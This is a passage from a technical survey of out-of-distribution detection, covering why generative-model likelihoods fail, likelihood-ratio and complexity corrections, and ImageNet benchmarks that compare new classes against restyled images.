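log p(x) = Σ_d log p(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1})

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.99 to a black pixel among black neighbours and 1/16 to the value of a pixel inside a garment. The first adds 0.014 bits to the picture's negative log-likelihood, and the second adds 4 bits. The total for a 784-pixel picture is about 640 bits if 80% of it is black background and about 1,570 bits if half of it is, so the picture with more background has the higher likelihood, whatever it shows.

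Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a model trained on Fashion-MNIST. An image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and maps of each pixel's contribution showed that background pixels dominated the likelihood. MNIST digits, which have large black backgrounds, scored higher than clothing.

Their remedy uses a second model with the same architecture, trained on images in which they had replaced pixels at random. They recommend replacing 10% to 20% of the pixels, enough to damage the objects while leaving the general statistics of the background. The score is the log of the ratio between the two densities:

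LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

where θ is the ordinary model and θ₀ the background model. If both predict the background equally well, its terms cancel and the objects decide the score. With Fashion-MNIST as the reference and MNIST as the new data, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN it rose from 0.095 to 0.930. The evidence about black pixels comes from the first pair alone, and CIFAR-10 photographs rarely have a uniform background, so for the second pair the diagnosis rests mainly on the success of the remedy.

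The method also improved detection on DNA sequences from bacteria, though by less. The nuisance factor there was the share of the bases G and C, which varies widely between bacteria and strongly affected the likelihood. The ratio raised the AUROC for new bacterial classes from 0.626 to 0.755. The Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's features reached 0.942 on the clothing and digits but only 0.525 on DNA.

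Ren and colleagues count an input as out-of-distribution only if its class is new, so by their definition cancelling the background only helps. A team whose classifier relies on the background, as some bird classifiers rely on water, would lose a warning it needs when the background changes. For CIFAR-10, however, Ren and colleagues chose the background model's settings by how well the score detected grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, a shift that their definition excludes because it leaves the classes unchanged.

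### Simple images and compressed file size

A black background is one way an image can be simple. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, proposed that simplicity in general raises the likelihood. They started with images of random noise, averaged the pixels in blocks of increasing size, and scaled the results back to 32 by 32. The largest block turned the image into a single colour. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose with each increase in block size.

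They then measured complexity by L(x), the size of the image in bits per dimension after lossless compression, for example as a PNG file. Across all their image collections, the correlation between this size and the likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. File size alone would have been almost as good a detector as the generative model, and almost as bad. Their corrected score subtracts it:

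S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with both terms in bits per dimension. A high S means that a general-purpose compressor describes the image better than the trained model does, relative to other images. It is a likelihood ratio like that of Ren and colleagues, with the compressor as the background model and no second network to train.

| New images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
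|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
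| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

*AUROC values from Serrà and colleagues for models trained on CIFAR-10. The reference images are the CIFAR-10 training photographs.*

The noise row shows that the simplest fix, flagging high likelihood instead of low, would not work. It would raise the AUROC for SVHN from 0.083 to 0.917 but lower the AUROC for noise from 1 to 0.

The CIFAR-10 test images in the last row serve as a control. They come from the reference distribution, so a perfect detector would score 0.5 on them. Glow with S scores 0.618, presumably because the model fits its training images slightly better than any others. Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs but different classes, must have the same cause. With PixelCNN++ the two scores are 0.535 and 0.514, which hardly differ. The correction fixes the ranking of collections that look unlike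 CIFAR-10, but it helps much less with new kinds of object in photographs of the same style.

### Neighbouring pixels, and a flow trained on features

Neither diagnosis explains why a flexible network should learn so little about the content of its training images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced this to the layers from which Glow and a similar flow, RealNVP, are built. Each coupling layer leaves one part of the image, x_id, unchanged and uses it to transform the rest:

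y = (x_change + t(x_id)) · exp(s(x_id))

The volume term of the layer is the sum of the values s, so training favors large s. But a large s also magnifies the bracketed term, x_change + t(x_id), and large outputs are unlikely under the Gaussian. A large s therefore raises the overall likelihood only if −t(x_id) is close to x_change, which means the layer must predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones.

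The hidden pixels usually form a checkerboard, so each has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels mostly have similar colours in both clothing and digits. A RealNVP trained only on Fashion-MNIST predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, especially in large areas of one colour. This explains the effect of both black backgrounds and simple images. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) reports a similar result for a model without coupling layers, a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, which reconstructs house numbers with lower error than CIFAR-10 photographs.

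When Kirichenko and colleagues instead hid the whole top or bottom half of the image, the flow could still predict the hidden half. Its first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it to predict the top. Adding a narrow bottleneck to the networks inside the layers made this harder. With the bottleneck, a flow trained on clothing correctly gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing, but a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

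Flows had enough capacity to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. When trained to give CIFAR-10 a high likelihood and SVHN a low one, they learned to do so, but they still gave faces about as high a likelihood as CIFAR-10. Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that the ordinary training objective does not determine the likelihood of images outside the training set. For any density and any finite set of other images, a second density agrees with the first on every training image and is as high as one likes on the others. Both score equally well in training, so the architecture and the training procedure determine which images the model treats as unusual.

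In their last experiment, they kept the flow but changed the representation. They passed all images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained RealNVP on the resulting 1,792 features. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting SVHN images rose from 0.060 on pixels to 0.733 on features. With one trained on CelebA faces, it rose from 0.063 to 0.9999. There are only about 40% fewer features than pixel values, so the lower dimension is unlikely to explain the gain. A more likely reason is that EfficientNet had learned to distinguish objects. The experiment tested only other image datasets, so it does not show how the flow on features would react to a harmless change of camera or lighting.

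### A perfect density model

All these explanations leave room for hope that a better model of the pixels would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it would not, even with unlimited data and no estimation error. They start from a principle: whether an object is anomalous should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions of it a detector receives. An invertible function f preserves all information, so x and f(x) should give the same verdict. Densities violate this principle, because

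p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Stretching a region spreads its points out and lowers the density there, and compressing it does the opposite.

A standard normal variable x has density 0.399 at 0 and 0.0044 at 3, so a detector that uses density scores 3 as about 90 times less typical than 0. The same points can be represented by y = Φ(x), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of the distribution below x. The two points become 0.5 and 0.99865. The density of y is the density of x divided by the derivative of Φ, which is the normal density itself. This gives 0.399/0.399 at the first point and 0.0044/0.0044 at the second, so the density of y is 1 at both, as it is everywhere else between 0 and 1. The detector can no longer rank any point above another, although each y still identifies its x exactly.

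A map can also reverse the ranking. Stretching the line about fourfold around 0 and compressing it to 0.0044 of its length around 3 gives the first point a density of 0.1 and the second a density of 1. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some invertible map produces densities equal to any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, a map can exchange the densities of a typical and an unusual point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training a network until its features follow a standard Gaussian therefore does not guarantee that unusual inputs end up far from the centre.

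The argument also applies to typicality, which *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) had proposed as a remedy. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie about 55 units away from it. The typicality test therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is far above or below the average for the reference data, which catches several of the cases that plain likelihood gets wrong. But after the map Φ, every point has exactly the average log-density, so the test cannot flag any input as atypical.

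Le Lan and Dinh argue that pixel values are themselves the product of choices about sensors, colour processing and downsampling, none of them made with anomaly detection in mind. This answers the objection that pixels are a natural description of a photograph, whereas nobody feeds Φ(x) to a detector. They concede that their formula does not apply directly to digital pixels, which take only 256 values, because renaming discrete values does not change their probabilities. But they point out that somebody still chose how finely to divide the values, and that this choice affects the probabilities.

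Le Lan and Dinh also disagree with work from the same period that attributes the high scores of house numbers to errors in the learned density. That work assumes that typical and anomalous images never overlap, so a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh object that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either collection makes the two overlap.

The argument establishes that a density value is uninformative for anomaly detection until someone has justified the representation. The work on variance, simplicity and neighbouring pixels, not this argument, predicts whether pixel likelihood will fail on a given pair of collections, and in which direction. Density can still be useful. On two tables of physics measurements, flows trained by Kirichenko and colleagues separated one class from the other with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88.

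Ratios of two densities avoid the problem because an invertible change of description divides both densities by the same determinant. The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues is therefore unaffected by such a change if both densities are exact. An f-divergence between reference and new inputs is also unaffected. However, Le Lan and Dinh note that the user has to supply the second density, which amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like.

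### Diffusion models and label-preserving shifts

Later detectors use diffusion models, more powerful generative models that create images by removing noise step by step. Most early versions added noise to a new image, used the model to remove the noise, and measured how much the result differed from the original. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) returned to likelihood and found that image complexity still strongly affects the part of the likelihood that comes from low noise levels. The paper corrects for this with another likelihood ratio and reports results comparable to the best generative detectors.

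These corrections treat sensitivity to low-level detail as a fault, but Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) use it in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* to detect a degraded sensor when the subjects of the pictures stay the same. Their method, CovariateFlow, blurs an image to get its coarse content x_L and subtracts this from the original to get the fine detail x_H. A flow then learns log p(x_H | x_L), the log density of the detail given the content. The method should therefore flag a familiar subject with unusual noise but accept an unusual subject with normal detail. Viviers and colleagues report that a score combining likelihood with a measure of typicality accurately detects artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs.

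Their definition of covariate shift requires the distribution of the coarse content to stay the same. An even tint over every picture breaks this condition because it changes x_L, even though it changes no label. They also detect shifts regardless of the downstream task, and present this as an advantage over methods tied to one classifier. An alarm can therefore indicate a faulty camera, but not whether the deployed model's error has risen.

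A single score also makes it hard to tell one kind of shift from another. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied several common scores to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The scores separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but overlapped heavily across different kinds of unfamiliar image. Flipped photographs and adversarial examples both scored relatively close to the reference images, while butterflies and MNIST digits scored further away. Classifiers often train on mirrored photographs and handle them well, whereas adversarial examples are designed to cause errors, so shifts with similar scores can differ greatly in the harm they cause.

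Jaziri and colleagues prove that if a single score gives the same value to many different inputs, it cannot distinguish some shifted datasets from each other or from the reference data. For example, the density of a two-dimensional standard normal distribution depends only on the distance from the centre. If all new points come from the left half of the distribution, their densities have the same distribution as if they all came from the right half or from the whole.

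Their own method, DISC, keeps several measurements from different stages of a diffusion model's denoising. In one example using a model trained on butterflies, a measure of structural similarity separated flipped and partly blacked-out images from normal ones, while a measure of perceptual similarity reacted more to CIFAR photographs. They report that the combined measurements match or outperform existing detectors and can also identify the type of shift. A team could use this to discard corrupted images and collect images of new classes for retraining.

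## New styles against new object classes: detectors on ImageNet classifiers

Many teams compute an OOD score from the classifier they have already deployed, which avoids the time and data needed to train a flow or diffusion model to score images. Researchers designed most of these scores to detect new classes (semantic shift) and often test them on classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. A drawing or an embroidery of a known class is a label-preserving shift. How strongly a score responds to each kind of shift depends partly on which of the classifier's layers it uses.

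### Three scores and the layers they read

Near its output, an image classifier computes a list of features h, which researchers call the penultimate layer. A last layer with weights W and constants b turns them into one number per class, the logits:

z = Wh + b

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class:

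MSP(x) = max_c p_c

The energy score uses the logits before this conversion:

S(x) = log Σ_c exp(z_c)

For both scores, a low value marks an unusual image. The nearest-neighbour score reads the penultimate layer instead. It scales every list of features to length one and measures the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest training image, whose features are h_k:

D(x) = ‖ h/‖h‖ − h_k/‖h_k‖ ‖

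Here a high value marks an unusual image.

These scores are insensitive to different changes. With three classes, logits of 10, 0 and 0 give an MSP of 0.9999 and an energy score of 10. If all three logits fall by 5, the MSP stays the same while the energy score drops to 5. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, has 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, so its features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. Such a change can alter the nearest-neighbour score without changing the prediction, the MSP or the energy score.

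ViM (virtual-logit matching) uses both layers. It takes the part of h that lies outside the directions in which the training features vary most and converts its length into an extra logit. An image counts as unusual if this logit is large compared with the logits of the real classes.

### Choosing 637 new classes in the old style

Earlier tests often took their new classes from a different source than ImageNet, so a detector could do well by reacting to the style of the pictures. To avoid this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, took new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 known classes come, because its photographs were all gathered in the same way.

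Deciding which classes were really new was the hard part. ImageNet arranges its classes by WordNet, a database that groups nouns under broader nouns. Yang and colleagues removed the known classes and everything above or below them, since a picture of a frozen dessert may well show ice cream. They also removed all living things, because WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories. It does not place cattle under herbivores, although pictures of herbivores include cattle.

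Another problem is that a classifier may have learned a broader distinction than its labels suggest. A network trained to tell dogs from vehicles may in effect tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is only a new variety of a known class. Such cases were also excluded.

Removing related classes and living things left 5,074 candidates, too many to compare by hand with all 1,000 known classes. Yang and colleagues compared only classes that share a direct parent in WordNet, which reduced about five million pairs to 13,831. They dropped classes that people confuse in photographs, such as violas and violins. After 26 hours of selection and review, they had 31,807 images from 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors. The collection contains no animals or plants, so it cannot show whether a detector would notice a new species.

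### Renditions of known classes against photographs of new ones

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. For new styles, they used ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of 200 known classes in forms such as cartoons, origami, tattoos and toys, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains 50,000 sketches of all 1,000 classes. The detectors had to rank photographs of new classes as more unusual than these restyled images. Researchers working on ImageNet usually report AUROC as a percentage, so chance is 50.

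| Score | Layer it reads | New classes against renditions | Against sketches | Against ordinary photographs | OpenImage-O against ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Output | 48.0 | 46.4 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| Largest logit | Output | 40.4 | 41.0 | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| Energy | Output | 38.9 | 39.9 | 79.9 | 87.6 |
| ViM | Penultimate and output | 35.9 | 31.8 | 79.8 | 88.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | Penultimate | 36.9 | 26.3 | 59.3 | 76.0 |
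| ASH-B | Penultimate | 46.2 | 41.8 | 79.5 | 90.1 |

*AUROC in percent, averaged over 13 networks. OpenImage-O is an older collection of new classes from a source outside ImageNet. ASH-B removes and rescales activations in the penultimate layer before scoring.*

Values below 50 again mean that the ranking is reversed. ViM scores a random rendition of a known class as more unusual than a random photograph of a new class 64.1% of the time. As with pixel likelihood, reversing the score would not help, because the AUROC against ordinary photographs would fall from 79.8 to 20.2. MSP is the best of the nine on this comparison, but at 48.0 it hardly distinguishes renditions from new classes.

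If a team sets each detector's threshold to reject 75% of the new-class photographs, MSP also rejects 18% of the ordinary photographs and 41.9% of the renditions that the classifier labels correctly. These shares are 19.3% and 61.2% for energy, 22.2% and 68.8% for ViM, and 57.8% and 83.1% for the nearest-neighbour score. A team that compared MSP and ViM only on ordinary photographs would see little difference, but ViM rejects many more of the correctly labelled renditions, such as drawings.

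The last two columns show that the ranking depends on the test collection. On OpenImage-O, ViM and ASH-B beat MSP by 4.3 and 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, where the new classes look like ordinary ImageNet photographs, ViM matches MSP and ASH-B does slightly worse. Yang and colleagues examined the images on which these detectors disagree most with MSP and found that ViM tends to flag those that look like textures and ASH-B those that look like text. OpenImage-O apparently contains more of both kinds of image than ImageNet-OOD does.

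Yang and colleagues tested whether the detectors flag renditions more often simply because renditions differ more from ImageNet photographs overall. They measured each image's distance from its closest ImageNet photograph, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on another dataset. At equal distances, energy and ViM still detected renditions better than new classes. For energy, the fitted AUROC at distance zero was about 86 for renditions and 77 for new classes. The corresponding gap for MSP was not statistically significant. These results depend on the separate network, since another encoder might put the renditions further away.

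### A zoomed ostrich and networks without training

A detector's score can fall even when the classifier's prediction stays correct. A ResNet-50 recognized an ostrich in one photograph with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP, energy and ViM all scored the picture as more familiar than 99% of the new-class photographs. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on it, the ResNet-50 still recognized the ostrich, with 98% confidence. The zoomed picture still scored as more familiar than 95.3% of the new-class photographs by MSP, but the figure fell to 83.7% by energy and only 61.6% by ViM.

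This can happen because the scores are computed differently. When all the logits fall by a similar amount, the energy score drops but the probabilities hardly change, and ViM also responds to feature changes that do not affect the logits. A single picture cannot show how common such cases are, but the shares of correctly classified renditions that each score rejects show the same pattern.

Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. They argue that because these networks have not been trained on any images, no image should count as familiar or unfamiliar, and every detector should score an AUROC of about 50. The detectors did score about 50 on the new-class photographs. But they rated blurred versions of ImageNet photographs as more unusual than the originals, and noisy versions as less unusual. They also tended to rate renditions as less unusual.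 Results were similar for two other convolutional architectures.

A likely reason is that noise adds sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which produce larger activations even under random weights, while blur removes those differences. Random weights still define a representation, as in Rabanser and colleagues' untrained autoencoder. The check shows that part of a detector's reaction to blur and noise can come from the architecture alone, but it does not measure how much of the reaction remains after training. Training reverses the direction for renditions, which detectors on trained networks rate as more unusual.

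### Evidence that content matters more than style

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, judged the same kinds of detector more favourably. They objected to sorting images into known and new classes, because an "African bush elephant" is hardly new to a classifier trained on the "African elephant" class. Instead, they graded each ImageNet-21K image by how far its content and style were from those of the closest ImageNet-1K image.

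They used CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in one feature space, to separate content from style. They wrote captions that differ only in the object or only in the style, and learned a rotation of the features that makes one half respond to the object and the other half to the style. The same rotation splits the features of a picture because CLIP aligns pictures with captions. They divided content changes and style changes into eight levels each and tested detectors on a ResNet-50.

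For MSP, the AUROC changed by 5.59 points per level of content and by 1.95 points per level of style. For the nearest-neighbour score, it changed by 6.64 and 2.18 points. More unusual content made detection easier, and more unusual style made it slightly harder. The AUROC of GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, changed little with either. Long and colleagues suspect that GradNorm relies on low-level detail that CLIP does not encode, so their scale would not capture the differences that affect it.

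The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Most ImageNet-21K pictures are photographs like those in ImageNet-1K, so the eight levels of style cover a narrow range, and one level of style may be a smaller change than one level of content. When Long and colleagues generated images in more extreme styles, such as papercuts, many detectors flagged them more easily as the style became more unusual. Content therefore affects most of these scores more than style does when the differences between photographs are small, but a style as unusual as a papercut or tattoo can be enough to trigger an alarm.

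### When an alarm on a sketch is false

Whether an alarm on a sketch of a known dog breed is a mistake depends on what the team wants to find. A team collecting pictures of new classes for retraining has no use for the sketch. A team that wants to stop wrong predictions needs an alarm on exactly the sketches that the classifier gets wrong. Someone who maintains the cameras may want to know that sketches have appeared.

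| Image | Goal: find new classes | Goal: find the model's errors | Goal: find any shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph, classified correctly | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Ordinary photograph, misclassified | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Sketch of a known class, classified correctly | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Sketch of a known class, misclassified | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
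| Photograph of a new class | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

*The correct response to five kinds of image under three goals.*

The second goal is closest to harm as Podkopaev and Ramdas define it, because it concerns the deployed model's errors. MSP beats all the newer scores on this goal in every test by Yang and colleagues. For ordinary and new-class photographs together, MSP separates correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 86.9, compared with 83.1 for energy, 82.5 for ViM and 55.0 for the nearest-neighbour score. When renditions replace the ordinary photographs, the AUROC is 76.1 for MSP, 66.4 for energy, 67.1 for ViM and 52.7 for the nearest-neighbour score.

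The largest logit is slightly better than MSP at finding new classes (80.5 against 79.8) and clearly worse at finding errors (84.1 against 86.9). This is odd at first sight, because a photograph of a new class always counts as an error. The explanation lies in how the AUROC for new classes is made up. If the classifier labels a share a of ordinary photographs correctly, then

AUROC = a · A_correct + (1 − a) · A_wrong

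where A_correct compares new classes with the correctly classified photographs and A_wrong compares them with the misclassified ones. For MSP the two parts are 86.9 and 54.7, and for the largest logit 86.3 and 61.8. An accuracy of 77% gives totals of 79.5 and 80.7, close to the reported figures.

The largest logit's advantage therefore comes entirely from scoring misclassified photographs as more familiar. This improves the detection of new classes but makes errors on known classes harder to catch. A benchmark that measures only the detection of new classes will rank such a score higher, even though it is worse for a team that mainly wants to prevent wrong answers.

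### Counting new styles as normal

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) made the first goal stricter in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Earlier benchmarks either left out restyled images of known classes or treated them as shifts to detect. Yang and colleagues argue that this contradicts the main aim of machine learning, which is to handle inputs that look different from the training data. In their full-spectrum setting, a detector must accept known classes in any style and reject only new classes.

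Their clearest example uses a small network trained on MNIST digits, with pictures of letters as the new class. With only MNIST digits as normal images, MSP detected the letters with an AUROC of 88.8. When handwritten postal digits and SVHN house numbers also counted as normal, the AUROC fell to 32.5. These added digits make up 78% of the normal images in the second test. If the network and the letters are the same in both tests, MSP's AUROC for the letters against the added digits alone must be about 17.

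However, an MNIST network probably misreads many house numbers. On those images, a low MSP correctly signals an error, but the full-spectrum setting counts it as a false alarm. That setting suits a team whose model is robust to style or that handles errors by other means.

Jingkang Yang and colleagues propose a score called SEM, which subtracts the style from the features. They fit one density to the features h of the last layers and another to the style statistics s, which are the mean and the standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer:

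SEM(x) = log p(h) − log p(s)

Like the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, this is meant to cancel what the two densities share. It is correct only if content and style are independent, and they are not when, for instance, most pictures of ships have blue backgrounds.

SEM scored 96.7 on the letters with the restyled digits present. In a second benchmark, a network trained on chest X-rays from one Spanish image bank had to accept X-rays from two other sources and reject CT scans. MSP scored 11.3 and SEM 99.5. When the training data were CIFAR-10 photographs, SEM's gain over MSP was much smaller, from 71.6 to 75.7 on the new classes most similar to the known ones.

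Subtracting the style explains less of this than one might expect. On the digits, the density of the last-layer features alone averaged 87.3 for the similar new classes, and the style term raised this only to 88.5. The style term helped more with new images that look nothing like digits, raising the average from 60.8 to 69.7.

In the older test without restyled digits, the style term alone detected the letters with an AUROC of 99.8, well above MSP. A detector that uses only the first layer's channel statistics can therefore score almost perfectly on that test without recognizing digits.

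### Photographs under real lamps and camera settings

The case for flagging new styles depends on how often they reduce the model's accuracy. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this with a real camera in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 pictures of them, with the ceiling lamps on or off and different settings for light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 86.3% of the original photographs but only 32.2% of the pictures taken with automatic exposure. With the best manual setting, which they identified afterwards, it reached 80.1%.

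None of these pictures changed label, although the most extreme settings erased much of what they showed. If a drop of up to ten percentage points in accuracy is tolerable, the best setting is harmless and automatic exposure is very harmful. A rule that accepts all restyled images would therefore suppress an alarm about a camera that makes the classifier wrong two times out of three. Flagging them all, the rule that Baek and colleagues attribute to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), would raise alarms about a setting that lowers accuracy by only six points.

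Baek and colleagues therefore favour judging each image by whether the model classifies it correctly. Using an EfficientNet, a lighter network, they compared average scores with accuracy across 54 combinations of lighting and camera settings. MSP generally rose and fell with accuracy. ViM followed accuracy much less closely, and rated the images as increasingly familiar as accuracy approached zero. On five collections of new classes, however, ViM was better than MSP.

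These are photographs of a screen, and Baek and colleagues note that real objects interact with light differently. Still, the results agree with those of William Yang and colleagues on renditions in showing that a score can be good at detecting new classes but poor at identifying which restyled images the model gets wrong.

### How training and architecture change the ranking

No score is best for every classifier, because a score's performance also depends on how the network learned its features. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers, mostly with small images. Scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at finding errors on ordinary test images for both architectures. For images from other collections, energy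 and the largest logit did well on the convolutional networks when the new images were similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features did relatively better as the images became less similar. On the transformers, the best scores for these images were often those that measure how badly a few main directions reconstruct the features.

They link these differences to neural collapse, a state in which the features of each class gather tightly around their average and the averages line up with the weights of the last layer. They used only measurements of this state to predict a shortlist of about eight scores for each new network. On a second family of convolutional networks, the best score on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest single score and the best of all 22. But on 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same size did about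 as well, so testing several scores on the actual classifier is still safer for ImageNet.

### Sparse features from earlier layers

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, read several layers of the classifier instead of only the last ones. A sparse autoencoder encodes a layer's activations, instead of an image, as a list of numbers, most of which must be zero. Ideally each number then stands for one visual concept, such as brown and white dogs. They trained one autoencoder for each of four layers of a vision transformer. Let u_l(x) be the sparse list for image x at layer l, and m_l the average list for training images of the class that the network predicts. The score is the average similarity over L layers:

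S(x) = (1/L) Σ_l cos(u_l(x), m_l)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists, and a low value marks an unusual image.

On eight collections of new classes, the method had an average AUROC of 92.4, compared with 89.4 for the next best. It scored 98.6 on MNIST digits, against 94.7 for the best competitor, and 95.3 against 92.5 on texture pictures, but only 87.3 against 87.2 on NINCO, a collection of new classes that people checked by hand. Most of the improvement thus comes from pictures that look unlike ImageNet photographs, where both style and content change. On a ResNet-50, the average lead was only 0.3 points. The architecture again made a large difference, since the energy score averaged 87.1 on the ResNet-50 and 70.8 on the transformer.

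NINCO and the renditions of ImageNet-R were easiest to detect in the last layer, while textures and corrupted photographs were easier to detect in earlier ones. In the last layer, corrupted photographs largely overlapped with ordinary ones. Karmacharya and colleagues regard this overlap as a drawback because they also want to detect corruption. For a team with the full-spectrum goal, the overlap is an advantage, and adding the early layers would bring back alarms that using the last layer alone avoids.

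The sparse features also give some indication of what has changed. Karmacharya and colleagues had a vision-language model name each feature based on the training images that activate it most, then judge whether the names fit new images. The names fit ordinary images more often than shifted ones, especially in later layers. But the same kind of model wrote and judged the names, and the test used only 200 images of each sort.

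### Shifts in style and class at the same time

In deployment, new classes and new conditions can arrive together, as when an unfamiliar vehicle appears in fog. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same corruption to known and new classes. Detectors that rely on statistics of the training features fell to an AUROC of about 50 because fog or noise had moved both groups away from those statistics. The two groups were still separable in the features, but the best layers for separating them depended on the corruption, because noise mainly affected the later layers and defocus blur the earlier ones.

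Their method, DART, follows the movement. It keeps two average points in the features of each layer, one for known and one for new classes, and updates both with every batch. If d_known and d_new are the distances from an image to these points, its score is

1 − d_known / (d_known + d_new)

which is near 1 for a familiar image. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC at least 9 points higher than earlier methods on corrupted ImageNet pictures and 5 points higher on clean ones. In the main tests, however, half of every batch consisted of new classes, a much larger share than most deployed systems meet. The method starts by splitting a batch into two groups by MSP, and when a batch contains almost no new classes, the second group may consist mostly of known classes that look difficult.

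### Scoring the parts of an object

Component-based detection tries to leave style and background out of the representation from the start. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model to list the visible parts of each known class, then use CLIP to look for these parts in the image. One score measures how well each part matches its description, since a bucket may differ from a basket only in the texture of its body. Another measures whether the parts fit together, since a cup may have familiar parts in an arrangement that no basket has.

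They analyze why several parts work better than one. Suppose each listed part appears independently, with probability 0.8 in images of a known class and 0.5 in images of a new class. If the threshold accepts 95% of known images, their formula gives a false acceptance rate of about 31% with nine parts and 14% with sixteen. Adding parts helps less when their scores are correlated, as they are when all the parts pick up the same background, so the method blurs everything outside a part before CLIP encodes the image.

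Wenrui Liu and colleagues report a false-positive rate about 55% lower on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs in which the new species closely resemble the known ones. The blurring also makes the detector much less sensitive to a change of background. As with Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio, this is a drawback if the deployed classifier relies on the background.

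## Colour: ink marks in photographs of skin

An experimenter can change the colour of a mark without changing its shape, size or position, so colour is easier to study in isolation than style. Some medical photographs of skin show ink near the lesion or a coloured chart beside it, and neither mark determines whether the lesion is malignant. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors find such marks equally easily in every colour. Most detectors did better when the mark's colour resembled the lesion's, although researchers usually expect inputs to be harder to detect the more they resemble the training data.

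The title refers to a psychology experiment in which viewers counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many viewers did not notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

### Red ink and black ink

Anthony and colleagues took their photographs from ISIC, a public collection of skin images. They trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign lesions, using 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or charts. They then sorted the marked photographs by colour. The average lesion is reddish brown, with red, green and blue values of 176, 116 and 77, and they counted a mark as similar to a lesion if its average colour was close enough to these values. Red ink and red, orange and yellow charts were similar. Green, purple and black ink were not, nor were green, blue, black and grey charts.

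They then ran 40 detectors in 3,795 configurations, varying settings such as the layer a detector uses. Thirty of the detectors work on an already trained classifier, five change how the classifier is trained, and five use a separate model.

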